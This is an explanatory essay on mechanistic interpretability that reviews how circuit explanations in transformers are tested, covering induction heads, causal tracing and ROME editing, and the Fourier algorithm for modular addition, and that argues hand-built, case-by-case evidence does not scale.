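# How to judge whether a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is good, and why case-by-case evidence does not scale

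## What a mechanistic explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by describing the computation inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts mechanistic work with behavioural evaluation, which treats the network as a black box and studies only its inputs and outputs. For example, a behavioural study can establish that a language model repeats an unusual surname correctly, whereas a mechanistic explanation is a claim about which parts of the network carry out which steps of the repeating. What such a claim asserts depends on how the network is built.

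### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding, which is a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The layers of the network then add to that vector one after another. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. At any depth,

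stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's best guess at what comes next. (The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that analysts can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

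An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a set of neurons that transforms the vector at one position without access to any other position. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head also computes a value vector at each of these positions, which determines what it copies from there. It then sums the values, weighted by their shares of attention, and writes the result into the stream at the current position.

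Researchers usually use "component" to mean an attention head or an MLP or, at a finer grain, a single neuron. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training. Most experiments in the field consist of altering activations.

Because the stream is a sum, a component can read what any component in an earlier layer wrote. We can therefore draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every component in a later layer. A network with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs has 97 edges, counting those from the embedding and those to the output. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and edges, that a researcher identifies as responsible for a particular behaviour. This small network has 2^97 possible sets of edges, and GPT-3,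 with 96 layers, has far more.

### A vague claim and a precise one

Language models tend to follow the induction rule: after the tokens "A B ... A", they predict "B". A vague explanation of this behavior would be that the model contains induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. It is hard to know what evidence would count against this explanation, because it does not specify which heads are involved, on what text, or by what route.

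*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) removed some of the vagueness by defining an induction head by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens are a hard test because knowledge of English doesn't help with them. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention goes to the token that prefix matching requires. These criteria specify what the head does, but not how it does it. To attend to the right token, the head needs that token's key to carry information about the token *before* it, which the token's own embedding doesn't contain.

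The precise claim fills that gap. A post by the AI safety lab Redwood Research, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, sets it out for a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Its example is the surname Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The claim then runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "ley" it writes into the stream the information that "urs" came just before.
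2. In the second layer, heads 1.5 and 1.6 form their query at the final "urs" from that token's embedding alone, and their key at the first "ley" from what head 0.0 wrote there. Query and key match, so the attention goes to "ley".
3. The same two heads take their value from the embedding of "ley" alone. Writing it into the stream raises the logit of "ley".

Each step specifies a component, the information it carries and the only source of that information, so the claim can be refuted. If the queries also draw on other first-layer heads, step 2 is wrong as stated. Redwood's own tests showed that this simple version is incomplete.

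An explanation also needs something definite to explain. *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post that introduced Redwood Research's general method, defines a behaviour by a dataset and a function, and the explanation has to account for the function's average over the dataset. For induction, the dataset might hold prompts of the form "...AB...A" with B as the expected completion, and the function might be the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The choice of dataset matters because an explanation that fully covers the behaviour on random tokens may cover only part of it on ordinary web text. Induction is the only rule that helps on random tokens, but on web text the model may also have learned in training that "ley" tends to follow "urs", whether or not "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text.

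### Overwriting activations

Researchers test such claims by running the network, overwriting a component's activation partway through, and measuring how much the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this change the component's indirect effect, a term from the causality literature. The methods differ in what they replace the original activation with.

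The purpose of an ablation is to remove the information that a component carries. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over some set of inputs, and resampling ablation with the activation that the component had on another input, which the experimenter draws at random. A small invented example shows how far the three can differ. Let an induction head output a single number (real heads output vectors): 10 on prompts that contain a repeat and 6 on prompts that do not, with equally many of each, so that the mean is 8. Let B's lead over its nearest rival, in logits, be the head's output minus 5. On a prompt with a repeat, the results are these:

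| Operation | Head's output | Lead of B | Drop in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | none |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 | 10 |
| Mean ablation | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Resampling ablation | 6 or 10, equally often | 1 or 5, on average 3 | 2 on average |

The head matters five times as much when measured by zero ablation as by mean ablation. Its output of 10 is the sum of 8, the average over all prompts, and 2, which reflects the repeat and is the only part related to induction. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation around the average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives this decomposition for real attention heads. Zero is also an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and in the example no later component would ever have received a 0 in training. Mean and resampling ablation leave in place whatever is constant across the chosen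 inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this lets an experimenter isolate one language task and ignore others, such as generic grammar processing.

Mean and resampling ablation agree in the table only because the lead rises linearly with the head's output. Suppose instead that a later component passes the signal on only when it exceeds 9, so that the lead is 5 for an output of 10 and 0 for an output of 8 or 6. Mean ablation then gives a lead of 0, while resampling gives 0 half the time and 5 the other half, or 2.5 on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of inserting different activations. Redwood Research argues for resampling over the other two methods.

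Activation patching is the same operation as resampling ablation, and many papers use the terms interchangeably, but in patching the experimenter chooses the second prompt to trace one piece of information. Suppose the clean prompt is "red fox ... red", where induction predicts "fox", and the corrupted prompt is "blue fox ... red", which has no repeat. Suppose also that "fox" leads a fixed rival word by 6 logits on the clean prompt and by 0 on the corrupted one. If copying an induction head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the lead to 4.5, that head alone has restored 75% of the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run is noising, which might lower the lead only from 6 to 4, because a second induction head still runs on the clean prompt and supplies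 "fox" by itself.

Denoising thus tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Neither result implies the other. Redundant heads, as in this example, make each other seem less necessary than they are in the intact network. When components work only in combination, restoring one alone may have no effect even though the behaviour depends on it. For example, if we change the corrupted prompt to "blue fox ... green" and restore the output of the previous-token head, the counterpart of head 0.0, the information "preceded by red" returns to "fox". But the query now comes from "green", so nothing matches and the lead stays at 0. Noising that head in the clean run would nevertheless abolish the effect.

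A patching result reflects only the difference between the two prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that store which language the sentence is in. Neither experiment finds components that respond the same way to both of its prompts, such as any that detect a statement about a location.

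### Matching, completeness and legibility

Even if every such experiment comes out as the induction claim predicts, we can still question whether the explanation matches the network's computation, whether it is complete, and whether a person can understand it. Papers often fail to distinguish these questions.

To match the computation, an explanation must give what Redwood Research calls the "real reasons" behind the behaviour. The right output is not enough, because a circuit cut out of its network might produce the right token by a method that the intact network does not use. Completeness depends on what the explanation leaves out. In the fox example, an account of one induction head could be accurate in every detail and still omit the other head, which can produce most of the behaviour alone.

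An explanation can match the network and omit nothing, yet still be illegible. Elhage and colleagues show how to rewrite a one-layer transformer without MLPs as tables of how tokens raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. They hold that this leaves no algorithmic mystery in the model, but that the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold the model in their head. In the extreme case, the whole network is offered as an explanation of itself, which is accurate and complete but doesn't help anyone understand it. Barez and colleagues worry more about explanations that are legible but not faithful. They argue that researchers often demonstrate that people find an explanation clear and informative but pay less attention to whether it is true of the network, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

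All three can be checked for a circuit in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). The circuit has only 11 neurons and can be read as the rule "if a named character is hungry and went looking for something to do, predict a verb of eating". With every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit scores 0.95 for reproducing the full model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect. With the circuit's own neurons set to zero instead, the score is 0.2, where 0 would mean that none of the behaviour survives, so something outside the circuit also contributes. An intervention inside the circuit tests whether the rule describes what the neurons do. Forcing the neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value cut the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder". This is good evidence for that neuron's role, but the roles of the other ten need separate evidence.

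Researchers use different names for these properties. *Sparse Transformer* uses "faithfulness" for how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) tests *completeness* with nearly the same operation, replacing everything outside the explanation with baseline values. Barez and colleagues score this as *sufficiency*. To interpret a faithfulness score, readers need to know which activations the researchers replaced, and with what.

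People also disagree about how much legibility matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats faithfulness as non-negotiable and also requires legibility, so that a researcher can inspect an explanation and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Redwood's researchers were motivated largely by uses in which nobody needs to understand the explanation, such as a program that compares the structure of two models' explanations for signs of deception.

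Redwood holds that, on either view, all mechanistic work must answer the question "how well does this interpretation explain the phenomenon being studied?" The answer has to be a matter of degree because, as Miller and colleagues note, any interpretation is an approximation and will miss something. For the Dursley claim, the answer would be a figure for how much of the model's success at predicting "ley" comes from heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 working in the three steps given, and how much comes from anything else. When Redwood posed the question in 2022, researchers were mostly answering it with ad hoc tests.

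## The evidence papers have offered for their own explanations

Three well-known papers from 2022 and early 2023, on in-context learning, the recall of facts and modular addition, show what those tests looked like. In each case, the researchers designed their tests around the claim they had to defend. Comparing the tests requires a distinction between observing a network and intervening on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adapt a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as a head being active whenever the model refuses a request. The second is the effect of an intervention, such as the model refusing less often on the test prompts when the head is ablated. The third is the counterfactual, a claim about what the model would have done on one particular input if an activation had been different. Evidence from one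 rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Even within the second rung, an ablation that eliminates a behaviour shows only the effect of that ablation, since ablating other components might have had the same effect.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on random tokens, but the claim they defended was much broader. They proposed that these heads may be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it, and they measured it as the gap in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. The evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Olsson and colleagues arranged it in six arguments and graded each one themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction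 heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning:

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlation | Medium | Medium |
| 2. An architecture that makes induction easier brings in-context learning forward | Intervention on the architecture | Medium | Weak |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Intervention on the trained model | Strong | Not graded |
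| 4. Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Observed examples | Not graded | Plausibility |
| 5. The weights show how the heads work | Derivation from the weights | Weak | Not graded |
| 6. Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | Analogy | Not graded | Analogy |

The first argument rests on timing. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in loss jumps from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and stays there. Induction heads form in the same window. One-layer models never develop much in-context learning, and they cannot form induction heads either, because the mechanism needs a second head in an earlier layer. The same pattern would appear if the two developments had a common cause. The paper suggests that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make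 induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The timing evidence is also weaker for large models, because there were only about 15 snapshots of training to compare.

To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture. A "smeared key" supplies the information about the preceding token that an induction head otherwise gets from an earlier head, by mixing in the previous position's key:

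new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The result fits the hypothesis well. However, smeared keys help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token, and Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for the improvement. Larger models could have others as well.

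"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents its third argument, based on removing attention heads, as by far its strongest. Removing heads from trained attention-only models showed that almost all of their in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because in-context learning can also arise from interactions between heads and MLPs, and redundant heads can mask each other's importance. The paper includes no ablations of the full-scale models.

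The evidence for large models was mostly indirect. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the team found heads that pass the random-token test for induction and also do something more abstract. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes the categories of the two words, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. For the fifth argument, the team worked out from the weights of a two-layer model that such heads must help with repeated text, but they could not do the same for models with MLPs. The sixth argument extrapolates from the other five, so it adds no independent evidence. The strongest evidence therefore covered small models, although the main claim was about large ones. Olsson and colleagues were open about this, and said they wanted to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it is inconclusive.

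A sceptic could also have asked whether removing *any* heads would do similar damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show that this worry is justified for at least one family of image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its mean, then repeated the experiment with a disturbance of exactly the same size but with its channels shuffled. Averaged over the blocks of the smallest model, the two did almost equal damage, so most of the damage reflected where the disturbance landed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler control for induction heads. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of randomly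 chosen other heads had little or no effect.

That supports the causal role of induction heads, on a task that suits them, in models larger than the small ones on which Olsson and colleagues ran their ablations. The claim about in-context learning in general has less support. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. In its ablations, few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples, depends mainly on the function-vector heads. The two sets of heads overlap little, although function-vector heads also score fairly high on induction. These results are compatible with the 2022 measurements, because Olsson and colleagues deliberately measured loss by position instead of performance on few-shot tasks. What counts as "the mechanism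 of in-context learning" therefore depends on which of the two one measures.

### Locating and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They concluded that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and attention in later layers then carries it to the end of the sentence.

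The first test, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one activation gets its clean value back. The probability that returns is that activation's indirect effect.

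This is denoising with random noise in place of a second prompt. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored early activations while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. This removed most of the benefit of restoring the lowest layers, but holding the attention outputs instead caused no similar drop.

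The second test intervened on weights. If a middle MLP stores the fact, a change to that MLP should replace it. The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k\* is the MLP's typical internal activation at the end of the subject's name. An optimiser searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and the method then changes the matrix to

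W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k\* = v\*. The term C estimates how keys usually vary, based on Wikipedia text, and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. On 7,500 false facts, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the false facts, but 87.9% on paraphrases and only 40.4% on similar subjects.

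Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had shown the largest effects, and they took this agreement as confirmation. But the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Edits at a given layer did not work better when tracing placed the fact there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits at the layers normally changed still succeeded for many facts that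 tracing placed elsewhere.

There was hardly any variance to explain within a layer, since ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the finding also held for success on paraphrases, for another model and dataset, and for fine-tuning methods. Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing, for example by erasing a fact or by forcing the right answer out of a noisy prompt. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

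In their interpretation, tracing measures where a forward pass carries information about the fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. If they are right, the tracing results stand, but successful editing does not confirm them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, optimal edits at *random* locations could work as well as retraining the full model to behave as desired. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

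It is also unclear what an edit changes. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested whether edits carry over to synonyms and to the same fact stated in reverse, and ROME scored much lower on both than on the original statement. Meng and colleagues had already reported that a fact and its reversal need separate edits. An edit seems to change an association between particular words more than it changes the model's knowledge of the Space Needle.

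*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the heatmaps from causal tracing on the newer model Gemma-2-2B, and *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing methods, still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit. The results are less stable for individual facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing places the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Whether tracing helps with editing also seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement between localisation methods isn't enough to determine where to edit.

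### Modular addition

The third paper has the narrowest claim and the most complete evidence. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and thousands of training steps later it began to answer the rest correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what it had learned.

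Their answer is that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Its attention heads and MLP combine these waves through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and the logit for each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

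The network needs several frequencies because a single wave scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The wave for k = 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990, so the two waves together give it about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the key frequencies.

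Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence. Embeddings, attention patterns, neurons and logits all vary periodically with the inputs. The weights from the MLP to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and what the MLP supplies along each direction matches the predicted wave in a + b, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. At a finer grain, 433 of the 512 neurons follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. The fourth line consists of replacements and ablations, which test whether the approximations leave out anything that matters:

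| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions does worse than chance. Removing everything except those directions slightly improves the network's performance, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. The team also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits one at a time, and only removing the key frequencies hurt performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used three or four other frequencies each but showed the same pattern.

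Removing randomly drawn sets of frequencies would show how much damage to expect from losing several at once. Nanda and colleagues did not run this control, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does so for addition modulo 31, with 20 random draws per network. It also finds that the number of frequencies a network needs depends on how it learned. Networks trained by the standard method needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of full accuracy, while those trained by another learning rule needed 9.3.

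A harder question is whether the frequencies establish the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar transformer whose attention was constant, so that it could not use attention to multiply. Its embeddings still formed circles. But it seemed to average the two inputs' positions on the circle and read the answer from the direction of the midpoint, a procedure they named "Pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda's "Clock". The two predict different logits:

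Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. After Zhong and colleagues reduced this network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75%. So circular embeddings don't prove that a network uses the Clock, and explaining a lot of the variance is weak evidence for a formula until we know how well a rival formula does.

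Nanda's network had ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues agree that networks of that kind run the Clock. Others think the contrast between Clock and Pizza is exaggerated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two implementations of one more abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows down the set of possible answers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of circuits and found equivalent representations in both types of network. The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include, and that can't be settled by ablation.

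*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts the ablations as strong evidence that the Fourier components matter, but points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces them.

### Each test fits its own claim

The three sets of tests have little in common beyond the general idea of changing something inside the network:

| Paper | What the experimenters altered | What they had to know first | What they measured |
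|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Attention heads, and the architecture | Which heads complete repeated random sequences | Gap in loss between two positions in a text |
| Meng and colleagues | Activations on the subject's name, and MLP weights | Which tokens name the subject, and the right answer | Probability of that answer |
| Nanda and colleagues | Frequencies in the logits, and directions in the MLP's output | That the network computes with waves, and which ones | Loss on pairs held out of training |

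None of these tests would be enough to support another paper's claim. Removing frequencies makes sense only if the answers lie on a cycle, as numbers modulo 113 do and cities do not. Smeared keys help a model look one token back, which is the difficult step in induction but has no special role in recalling where the Space Needle is. Causal tracing could show that a sum depends on the embedding of the input *a*, but this is true of every correct method of addition, so the result would not favour rotation over a memorised table. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, another well-known result from 2022, also needed its own tests. We also cannot rank the three explanations by their scores, because 0.4 nats, 8.7 percentage points and a loss of 5.27 are measurements of different things. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their own analysis took a great deal of manual work and that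 their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

There is still a good case for working this way. A test built for one claim can be very demanding. The rotation hypothesis predicts which ten directions the logits will depend on and which wave each will carry, and it could easily have been wrong about any of them. The four lines of evidence can also fail separately. Someone who distrusts ablations because they push a network into unfamiliar states can still inspect the weights, and someone who suspects that the researchers imagined the pattern in the weights can check that deleting everything outside it lowers the loss. It is hard to think of a mistake that would produce all four results. In the other two papers, the lines of evidence support each other less. Those that bear on large models in the induction paper mostly share the same weakness, the lack of direct intervention, and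 in the paper on facts the second line turned out to address a different question from the first.

Replication in other settings strengthens the case for the explanation of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work in which Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a full-sized language model, handle both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. That finding concerns where the model adds, but it makes it less likely that compact addition circuits exist only in tiny networks trained just to add.

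Extending the explanation to a related task was less successful. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team generalised the rotation algorithm to other mathematical groups and reported that networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) use it too. Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under identical conditions, reverse-engineered them, and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm, based on sorting the permutations into subsets called cosets.

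## Why case-by-case evidence does not scale

A reader choosing between the two accounts of the permutation networks would need some group theory, an understanding of both sets of experiments, and a view on whether the two teams had measured the same thing. (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a third paper later found both accounts partly correct.) *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), the long write-up of Redwood Research's work from 2022, argues that this burden is a serious obstacle to scaling mechanistic interpretability.

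### The cost of judging a result

Chan and colleagues argue that because the tests are specific to each claim, the numbers mean little until the reader understands both the explanation and the behaviour. For example, the loss of 5.27 in the modular addition work is impressive only to someone who knows what loss guessing would give and why the team removed those ten directions. The reader then has to judge whether these were the right tests and whether something else could have produced the same numbers. There is no procedure for this step, so it relies on what Chan and colleagues call researcher judgment.

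Little of this effort carries over to the next result, so the work of checking grows with the number of results. Chan and colleagues say this makes it harder to scale to larger models, behaviours with subtler effects, and larger teams. A larger model has more components that might contribute to a behaviour, and so more rival explanations to exclude. A subtle effect is easy to confuse with the side effects of an ablation. In a larger team, most members have to rely on results they did not produce and have no time to master. If software agents also begin to propose circuits, the number of explanations will grow much faster than the number of people who can judge them.

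Ad hoc testing also slows down research. Chan and colleagues want to check explanations "in the inner loop". They would start with a broad claim, make it more specific step by step, and measure how much of the behaviour each version still explains. In the Dursley example, a researcher might first claim only that heads 1.5 and 1.6 matter, then that their keys depend on head 0.0, and finally that the keys depend on nothing else. With hand-designed tests, every version needs a new ablation. Ablations also tend to be better at showing that a component matters than at showing what information it processes.

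Chan and colleagues point to property-based testing, a technique from software engineering, as a model for something better. In an ordinary test of a sorting function, the programmer picks an input such as [3, 1, 2] and writes down the right answer, [1, 2, 3]. In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that must hold for every input, such as that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. A tool then generates hundreds of random lists and reports any for which the output breaks the rule. The programmer doesn't have to work out the answers beforehand or know how the function sorts.

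An explanation of a network implies rules of this kind too. If the query at "urs" depends on that token alone, then swapping in the query that the head computes at "urs" in some other text should not hurt the prediction, and a computer can try thousands of such swaps. These tests probably have the same limits as testing a sorting function on random lists, which may expose a faulty function but cannot prove one correct. A weak rule also lets bad functions through. For example, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule about ascending order. Chan and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that every explanation that passes their test is good.

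So far the argument is about how much expert time case-by-case evidence takes. Training more experts and moving slowly would be a reasonable response only if expert judgement were reliable.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

The simplest evidence about a neuron is a list of the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the top ten sentences for individual neurons in the last layer. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means. Its top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear role for the neuron.

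To see how common this is, the team annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences were for individual neurons and others were for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
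| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns the annotators saw were real, since they rarely agreed on one in the random draws. But inferring a role from a pattern would have been a mistake. There is no reason to expect training to give an arbitrary mixture of neurons a meaning, yet the mixtures looked as meaningful as the neurons did. Each neuron also showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction within one region tend to resemble each other.

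This was a small study of an old model, and lists of examples show only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. An expert could therefore reply that an intervention would have exposed the error.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Interventions can mislead as well. A network may represent a concept as a combination of many neurons, so researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

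hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with x but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x along. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run where it was 5:

| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
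| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to each unit, which activates h₂ and changes the output to 5. This is the same output we would get if the patch had found the unit that carries x, although neither h₁ nor h₂ passes x to the output when the network runs normally.

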